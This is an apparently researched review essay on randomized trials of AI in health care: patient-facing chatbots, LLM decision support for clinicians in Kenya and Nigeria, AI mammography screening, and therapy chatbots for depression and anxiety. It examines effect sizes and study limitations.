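A larger Google trial measured both people's ratings and the quality of the advice. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a structured one that ran on the same model. The structured chatbot helped people prepare for a medical appointment by asking about their health, telling them what to expect and helping them write a list of questions. Afterward, 73.8% of people who used the structured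 chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary one. Clinicians who did not know which chatbot had been used judged 67.2% of the structured conversations to be comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones.

However, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how people rated a conversation and how clinicians rated it. How well prepared a user felt was therefore a poor guide to how well the chatbot had prepared them by a clinician's standard.

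The trial provides less evidence about what happened at the appointments, because only 59 of the people who answered a survey two weeks later had seen a clinician by then. Of these, 71.7% in the structured group and 69.2% in the ordinary group said they had raised the topics they had prepared. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

The comparison of ratings also has a weakness, because the researchers analyzed only 802 of the 5,960 people they randomized. Most people never started a conversation, and many of those who did never discussed their health. The researchers excluded 63% of the conversations with the ordinary chatbot and 54% of those with the structured one. In the remaining conversations, people in the structured group were more often preparing to see a specialist (35.2% against 22.7%). Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the groups are still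 alike after these exclusions.

### Teaching the user and personalizing the answer

Another approach is to teach people how to talk to a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a Chinese chatbot that patients, caregivers and community health workers helped design. The developers added speech recognition for people who found typing difficult and made the chatbot work over poor rural connections.

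All 2,113 participants in the trial, who came from 11 provinces, used the P&P Care chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to watch short video lessons first, on topics such as how to start and end a conversation. The trial therefore did not test whether the chatbot was better than no chatbot. The team had considered a comparison group with ordinary medical care but found this impractical, partly because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

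Assessors read the conversations without knowing which group each person was in, and scored how well people understood their own health needs. People who had watched the lessons averaged 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.34 for the others, or about half a standard deviation higher. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people, and smaller in the countryside than in cities. The lessons had much less effect on satisfaction, which rose from 4.05 to 4.13.

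These scores are based on what people said to the chatbot, so they suggest that a little training helps people explain their problem, which many of the Oxford users failed to do. They don't show that people then chose better care. People who had watched the lessons also had longer conversations, which may have given the assessors more chances to find evidence of understanding.

A chatbot with access to a patient's records could also make up for what the patient leaves out. Hwang (2026) tested this in a pilot trial with dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals. One group used a GPT-4o chatbot that had their clinical data, a second used a chatbot with the same medical knowledge but no personal data, and a third received standard care. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about medication and diet than patients whose chatbot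 had no personal data (2.93 versus 3.86 on a five-point scale).

The effect size of 0.86 is large, but with 14 people per group the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.63. The personalized chatbot's advantage over standard care was smaller, at 0.64 for medication and 0.54 for diet, and neither result was statistically significant. The trial measured only whether patients felt they had the information they needed, not whether they ate differently, took their medication more reliably or stayed healthier. Hwang presents it as grounds for a larger trial.

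### Do people act on the advice?

Two trials tested whether chatbots could persuade parents to have their children vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Both measured whether parents intended to do so and whether they did. The trials therefore show whether a chatbot can move people toward a choice that doctors recommend, which is a narrower question than whether it helps them weigh up a decision.

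In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to one of four groups. One group received no message. The other three spent at least three minutes reading government leaflets, talking to GPT-4o in its usual style, or talking to GPT-4o in a shorter, chattier style. The researchers told GPT-4o to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated their child.

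Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, from 0 to 100. The average before the trial was 27. These are the effects on that rating immediately afterward, in standard deviations and compared with no message:

| Parents received | Effect on intention | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaflets | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, usual style | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
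| GPT-4o, chattier style | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The leaflets did at least as well as the chatbot, even though they weren't tailored to the parent. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with no message, they would have reported a clear success. The more conversational version of the chatbot produced less than half as much text as the usual one, which may explain its smaller effect.

The leaflets' effect also lasted longer. According to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), parents who had read the leaflets or talked to the chattier chatbot still had higher vaccination intentions than the no-message group after 15 days. After 45 days, only the leaflet group did. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the no-message group, though 45 days is a short time to arrange one.

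In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents started the session but didn't finish it, compared with 9 in the leaflet group. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and got similar results when they left those parents out. The difference in dropout might be larger outside a trial, where nobody pays parents to finish.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) found that access to an LLM chatbot changed parents' behavior in China. Researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes either to usual care, meaning whatever vaccine promotion was already under way locally, or to two weeks' chatbot access for the girls' parents. Among the 2,671 parents analyzed, 7.1% of the chatbot group had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the usual-care group. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a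 health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the usual-care group.

Most of the difference came from appointments. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the usual-care group had received the vaccine by the end of the two weeks, and some of the others may have missed their appointments. Usual care was also a weaker comparison than the leaflets in Sehgal and colleagues' trial, so a reminder or a good leaflet might have worked as well as the chatbot.

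The two trials may have come out differently because the parents differed in how willing they already were to vaccinate. Nearly three quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate their daughters, and the chatbot did not measurably increase that share. Many of them asked about cost, availability and how to make an appointment. The chatbot may have helped willing parents to act, whereas Sehgal and colleagues used theirs to try to change the minds of reluctant parents. The length of the conversations cannot explain the different results, since a typical session with the Chinese chatbot lasted 2.9 minutes.

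*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) followed 81 people for seven weeks while they recorded their meals in an app and discussed them with a chatbot. One group had a chatbot that only used fixed templates to summarize their eating. For a second group, an LLM reworded these messages to make them more varied. The third group had the reworded messages and an LLM trained to counsel people about problems such as eating under stress.

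In an earlier test, people had preferred about 65% of the reworded messages to the originals. In the trial, the rewording and the counseling had little or no effect on how closely people kept to their dietary goals, and no significant effect on their mood. One of 18 comparisons of diet between groups was significant, which is about what chance would produce. People with the counseling feature used the chatbot on more days than people with the basic version, but the researchers had prompted them to use it every week.

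The trial measured behavior, although participants reported their own meals. With fewer than 30 people per group, it could reliably detect only large effects, of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The LLM was small, its advice was often generic, and it had no access to the food diary when it counseled people. Some participants found the counseling unhelpful, and one complained that a remark about snacks providing energy could encourage bad habits.

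## Do patients do better when their clinicians get AI advice?

Many people in Bean and colleagues' trial left out important symptoms and then struggled to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Clinicians are trained to ask about symptoms and judge diagnoses, so they should have less trouble with both. AI advice might therefore help patients more if it went to their clinicians.

### The Penda trial

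Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu et al.) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with an LLM and 51 to work without one. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

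The tool, called AI Consult, ran GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic medical record. It automatically checked officers' notes as they worked and showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical concern. Officers could ignore its suggestions. The comparison group used the same record system with AI Consult switched off.

Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. The physicians, research assistants and patients did not know which officers had the AI.

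Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, but not significantly so (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a 95% credible interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went to hospital.

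The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

### Why the adjusted result favors the AI

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. The 23% decrease that NPR reported is the reduction in the odds after adjustment.

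The two figures can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomized clinical officers, and each officer's patients came from the clinics where that officer worked. With only 103 officers, the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585, and Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the AI has no effect.

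These invented figures show how that can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion and gives an odds ratio of about 0.75. The statistical model in the Penda trial made a similar adjustment for clinics and for individual officers.

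The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. The researchers' separate analysis by clinic favored the AI at 14 of the 16, but its model pulls uncertain estimates for single clinics towards the overall average, which makes the agreement among clinics weaker evidence. The whole trial had only 196 failures, or about two per officer, so the adjusted estimate rests on little data.

### Better records and unchanged treatment

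Six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated them higher when the clinical officer had AI Consult. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Notes were also more comprehensive. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its headline on these ratings rather than on the main outcome.

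Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference, however, in how often officers correctly prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs, diagnosed and started treating high blood pressure, or recognized malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons were too small to rule out a useful effect. The confidence interval for the odds of correct antibiotic use with the AI ran from half to one and a half times the odds without it. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the AI, more than the 4 cents per patient that the LLM cost to run, but the researchers had already seen the trial's data when they chose to analyze spending.

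Patients were about equally satisfied whether or not their clinicians had the AI tool, which the patients never saw. In a survey of 826 patients, the median satisfaction score was 4.0 in both groups, and the odds of high satisfaction were almost identical (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.49). The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

One possible reason for the weak effect on patients is that officers often did not follow the AI's advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officers' decisions about following it unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

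Officers rejected all of the advice in 232 cases, so they had followed some of it in at least 484 of the 716 cases with unjustified decisions. They may often have fixed one of the problems in an alert and left the rest.

Most of the patients were also likely to recover whatever the officer did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up within two weeks. Better treatment of a long-term condition such as high blood pressure might prevent a stroke years later, but a 14-day trial would not detect that.

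### The earlier study in the same clinics

Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, had already tested AI Consult between January and April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

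A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues calculated that using the tool in all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors and 29,000 treatment errors. Every clinician with the AI who answered a survey said it had improved their care.

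The later trial, which had a different funder (the Gates Foundation) and a different panel of reviewers, also found that AI Consult improved the written diagnosis and treatment plan. But it gives little reason to think that preventing 29,000 treatment errors would make a similar number of patients healthier.

This may be because most of the treatment errors that reviewers find in a record make no difference to whether the patient feels better a week later. The earlier study's figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those treated without the AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, so this explanation assumes that the others fared at least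 roughly the same.

Patients' reports are also an imperfect check on their care. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% versus 12.3%). The first group may have been content because they got the drugs they wanted.

The reviewers' ratings also have weaknesses. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Such disagreement would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but if the reviewers shared a preference for fuller notes, the AI could look better than it was, because the AI group wrote longer notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters in that group and 490 in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the records, and its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors,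 compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that the larger reduction may be because clinicians in the AI group had been writing notes that an LLM was checking.

Two differences between the studies might have weakened the trial's result. In the earlier study's first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians to use the tool, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Managers then tracked how often each clinician left red alerts unresolved and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. The trial offered no extra incentives to follow the advice, so its result is closer to what a clinic would get by just switching the tool on.

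Some of the trial's comparison group may also have already learned from the AI. The earlier study ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients four days later with a new random assignment, so some officers in its comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. During that time, the share of visits in which any part of a clinician's work triggered a red alert when first checked had fallen from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. If that learning lasted, the trial would underestimate what the tool does for clinicians who have never used it.

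### Doctors who saw the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better records mean better care by having a doctor examine each patient too. They worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan in random order without being told which was which.

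Physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the LLM's feedback, and said it had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The physicians saw little benefit. The share of plans with an error fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The share that left out a needed medication fell slightly, by 2.5 points from 38%, but health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

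After the LLM's feedback, health workers planned to test 14.5% of patients for anemia, up from 9.1%. Laboratory tests, used as an independent check, found anemia in about 11% of patients, but almost all the extra tests the health workers planned were for patients without it. The share of all patients who had anemia but would not have been tested for it barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%.

Abaluck and colleagues then had academic physicians review the records of 59 patients they had never met. These reviewers saw much more improvement than the physicians who had examined those patients. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of plans with each problem after the LLM's feedback. The 95% confidence intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published standard errors.

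| Problem with the plan | Reviewers who read the records | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) |

The intervals overlap, and the researchers had picked these patients partly because the physicians' ratings of the two plans differed sharply. Still, a study that relied on the record reviewers alone would have reported a clear success. A reviewer can check whether a plan fits the notes, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom or wrote down the wrong one. An LLM that reads the notes has the same limitation, so its advice can make a plan fit the notes better even when the notes are incomplete.

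This explanation may be incomplete. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training than the clinic physicians and may have been better at judging the long-term value of treating high blood pressure, but the clinic physicians may have judged more realistically whether a particular patient would keep taking the drugs.

Missing information was only part of the problem. The LLM's feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. Health workers were also only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

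The Penda researchers suggest that the AI might have helped more in clinics with lower standards. Penda's clinics were already unusually well run. Earlier automatic reminders and other efforts to improve quality had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The Kano result casts some doubt on this suggestion, because the health workers there made many more obvious mistakes and the LLM still did little to correct them. But the Kano study could not measure whether the LLM's advice affected patients' health, because for ethical reasons physicians, not the health workers, decided everyone's treatment.

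### Trials on written cases

Before these studies, most evidence on doctors and LLMs came from written cases, which give everyone the same account with no information missing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reported a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed such cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to it was not enough to bring the physicians up to its level.

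The same group found that GPT-4 helped more with treatment decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians said how they would manage five cases, such as whether to order another test or start treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. In an early version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 did alone.

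LLMs helped doctors more in the trial on treatment than in the trial on diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) points out that the two trials also differed in their tasks, information and scoring, any of which could explain the results. Both used a model from 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what LLMs can add.

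A more recent study of written cases, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), looked at what happens when the model is wrong. In it, 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an LLM's answer. The researchers did not tell them that some of the answers and citations were incorrect. The physicians' accuracy improved overall, but they also accepted some of the wrong advice.

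### Narrow systems

AI has a better record when it does one well-defined job. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a system that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the system rated as low risk, and two read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

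The trial randomized 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Radiologists might find more of these while missing dangerous ones.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next scheduled round or within two years. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

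The researchers set out to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningfully worse result. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so AI support narrowly met this criterion. The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no difference. Screening with AI detected a larger share of all the cancers (80.5% against 73.8% without it), without giving more healthy women false alarms.

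The extra detections are still hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but women in the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Standard screening might have found many of the other extra cancers at the next round, when they could have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

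One trial of a narrow system did find fewer deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For a randomly chosen group, it sent the physician a report, along with a warning if the patient had a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI classed as high-risk, whose death rate was 31% lower than that of high-risk patients in the other group (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

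These patients were much sicker than Penda's, so changes in their care were more likely to affect whether they lived. About 1 in 25 died within 90 days, whereas about 1 in 300 of Penda's patients died or went to hospital within two weeks.

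## Do AI chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

Clinicians who use AI tools decide what to do with the advice, but a therapy chatbot talks directly to people with symptoms, often for weeks. Its developers hope the conversations themselves will make these people feel better. Most trials of these chatbots measure symptoms with two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression (nine questions, scored from 0 to 27) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (seven questions, scored from 0 to 21). Higher scores mean worse symptoms.

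Luettgau and colleagues tested a single chatbot conversation about a personal problem in the general population and found no lasting benefit. Therapy trials, by contrast, mostly recruit people who already feel depressed or anxious, and how much a chatbot appears to help them depends heavily on what the comparison group gets.

### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College laboratory had been developing since 2019. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues from the Dartmouth team recruited 210 US adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to chat every day for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for the next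 four. They used it for an average of six hours in total.

Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. This figure compares users after eight weeks with the same people at the start, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. According to The Mental Elf's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points in the waiting-list group. If both groups started at about the same level, depression fell by about 27% among people who were only waiting. Slightly less than half of the 51% drop can therefore be credited to Therabot.

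The remaining benefit is substantial. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points without it. The effect size is about 0.6 when calculated directly from these changes, and about 0.85 in Heinz and colleagues' statistical model. The effect size was 0.84 for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37).

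Some of this benefit may not have come from the chatbot's advice. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. People who volunteer to try a chatbot may feel more hopeful when they get it and disappointed when they have to wait. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them, and according to The Mental Elf, they stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The results may therefore not apply to a chatbot that people use without supervision.

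Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group treated by therapists, so this claim relies on other trials with different patients. People given Therabot did better than those on a waiting list, but a workbook or a weekly phone call might have helped them as much.

### The same therapy in an app and a workbook

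*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Limbic, a London company, of its own app, Limbic Care. CBT teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep them anxious or low. The researchers recruited 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who were not seeing a therapist. Participants chose a six-week course on worry, low mood or sleep, and the researchers randomly assigned them to take it in the app or in a digital workbook.

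The workbook and the app contained the same lessons and exercises in the same order. The workbook presented them as text, pictures and blank boxes. In the app, a chatbot led people through the exercises, tailored them to each person's problems and offered open-ended conversation. The researchers encouraged everyone to use their materials four times a week but paid them only for completing surveys.

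People used the app far more, but their symptoms did not improve more.

| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes used | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7 points) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9 points) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but that group happened to start about one point higher and so had more room to improve. The rates of improvement did not differ significantly between the groups, so the larger fall is not evidence that the workbook was better. The confidence intervals for those rates imply that any difference over six weeks was probably smaller than one point on either questionnaire. The trial could therefore have missed a small advantage for the app, but probably not a large one.

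The recorded gap in use may be somewhat too large, because about 10% of the workbook group printed their copy and the researchers couldn't record how long they used it. But the gap also widened over time. By the last week, people were spending about five minutes in the app and half a minute in the workbook. App users found their program easier to use and more personal than workbook users did, but they were not significantly more satisfied with it or more likely to find it useful.

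One explanation is that neither version did much. The trial had no untreated group for comparison, and 16 minutes with a workbook is very little therapy to produce a three-point fall in anxiety. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both versions probably helped, because symptoms fell further than they usually do on a waiting list. But the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9 in four weeks, about as much as each of Limbic's groups did in six. That group probably started with more severe depression, though, so it would have had more room to improve.

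The researchers' other argument is that people who spent longer with either version improved faster. But people chose how much to use the materials, and those who were already recovering may have had more energy for them. People who completed more of the app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then picks an exercise, also had larger falls in anxiety, but this finding has the same problem. Limbic could test whether the guided sessions reduce anxiety by giving them to a random half of its users.

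Limbic also wrote the workbook and employed several of the researchers. Its interest in a favorable result makes the lack of a difference in symptoms more convincing. That interest would be a serious concern if the app had reduced symptoms more than the workbook, because a company could make its product look good by writing a poor workbook.

### A therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT

A specialized chatbot might help because of its therapeutic design, or any friendly conversation might work as well. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot trial of 147 adults. They assigned 44 to ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which the chatbot asks what people want to change and helps them find a small step towards it. Another 60 used ordinary ChatGPT and talked about whatever was bothering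 them. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. The remaining 43 only answered questionnaires, but they knew they would get access to ChatMind afterwards, so they were in practice a waiting-list group.

Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. The effect sizes were 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.84) and 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82). The difference between the two chatbots was 0.03 in ChatMind's favor. The trial provides no evidence that the therapeutic design added anything, but it had too few people to rule out a moderate advantage for either chatbot.

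The evidence that either chatbot helped is also fragile. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or the score on a second depression questionnaire. ChatMind's effect on the PHQ-9 only just remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing eight hypotheses, and they tested for a difference in only one direction. Both average effects were below 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters to patients. But that threshold applies to individuals, so some people may have improved enough to matter even if the average person did not.

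Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and followed a stricter format. The paper reports in one place that 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but in another it lists 76 as dropouts, which would leave only 71. Either way, a lot of data was missing, and the researchers had to use a statistical model to account for it.

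The researchers recruited some participants through VOS, a wellness app with the same parent company as ChatMind, and participants generally had favorable attitudes to AI. Both factors could make the chatbots look more effective than they would be for other people, but neither would obviously favor ChatMind over ChatGPT.

### A chatbot, group therapy or a waiting list

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports a much larger trial. In 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot platform called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list.

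At the end of the trial, students who had used Kai scored 2.15 points better on anxiety than those on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 2.65) and 1.99 points better on depression (1.35 to 2.63). Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the benefits.

Students who had used Kai also scored 2.17 points better on anxiety than those in group therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that students responded better to the AI than to group therapy. But Kai's advantage over group therapy was almost the same as its advantage over the waiting list, so on average, students in group therapy did about as well on anxiety as those who just waited. The result therefore doesn't show that Kai would beat effective group therapy.

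Well-being improved by 9.16 points more with Kai than on the waiting list and by 5.72 points more with Kai than in group therapy, which implies that group therapy gave some benefit. Depression outcomes were similar with Kai and group therapy, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*.

Shoshani and colleagues also found that students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot used it more and improved more. They suggest that the bond contributes to the benefit, but getting better may instead have led students to like the chatbot more.

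Shoshani, a psychology professor at Reichman University in Israel, led the trial in collaboration with Kai.ai, the platform it tested. An independent trial would be especially valuable because choices about how to run the group therapy could affect how effective the chatbot appears.

### A year with new and expectant mothers

Most of these trials lasted three months or less. In a trial that ran from October 2023 to December 2025, researchers followed 400 people in the US for a year. All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and all identified as members of a racial or ethnic minority. The researchers randomly assigned half to a maternal health chatbot and half to receive a children's book every month.

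After 12 months, the chatbot had made no measurable difference to anxiety or depression. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* that anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher with the chatbot (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and depression scores were 0.23 points lower (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals make an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. Gallagher (2026) adds in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* that the groups also did not differ in the share of participants with moderate to severe symptoms, emergency visits, postpartum checkups, use of effective contraception or hours of sleep.

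Most participants may have had little depression to relieve, which would make the average effect small even if the chatbot helped those who were depressed. Participants did not need to have symptoms to join, and *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about one in eight women have depressive symptoms around the time of birth. This explanation is more likely than a demanding comparison group, because few people would expect children's books to treat depression.

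The chatbot was also probably not designed as therapy. The trial's size and entry criteria match those in *Rosie the Chatbot*, Veeva's listing for a trial of a chatbot that answers health questions. In an earlier pilot, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, Rosie answered questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development.

A therapy chatbot did better with mothers who had symptoms of depression or anxiety. 2 Minute Medicine's *Mental health chatbot Woebot shown to help with postpartum depression and anxiety* describes a trial in which 184 of these women got either six weeks of CBT exercises from a chatbot or a place on a waiting list. The chatbot had large effects on scores from several questionnaires. But this trial differed from the year-long one in its chatbot, participants, length and comparison group, so comparing the two can't show how much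 each difference mattered.

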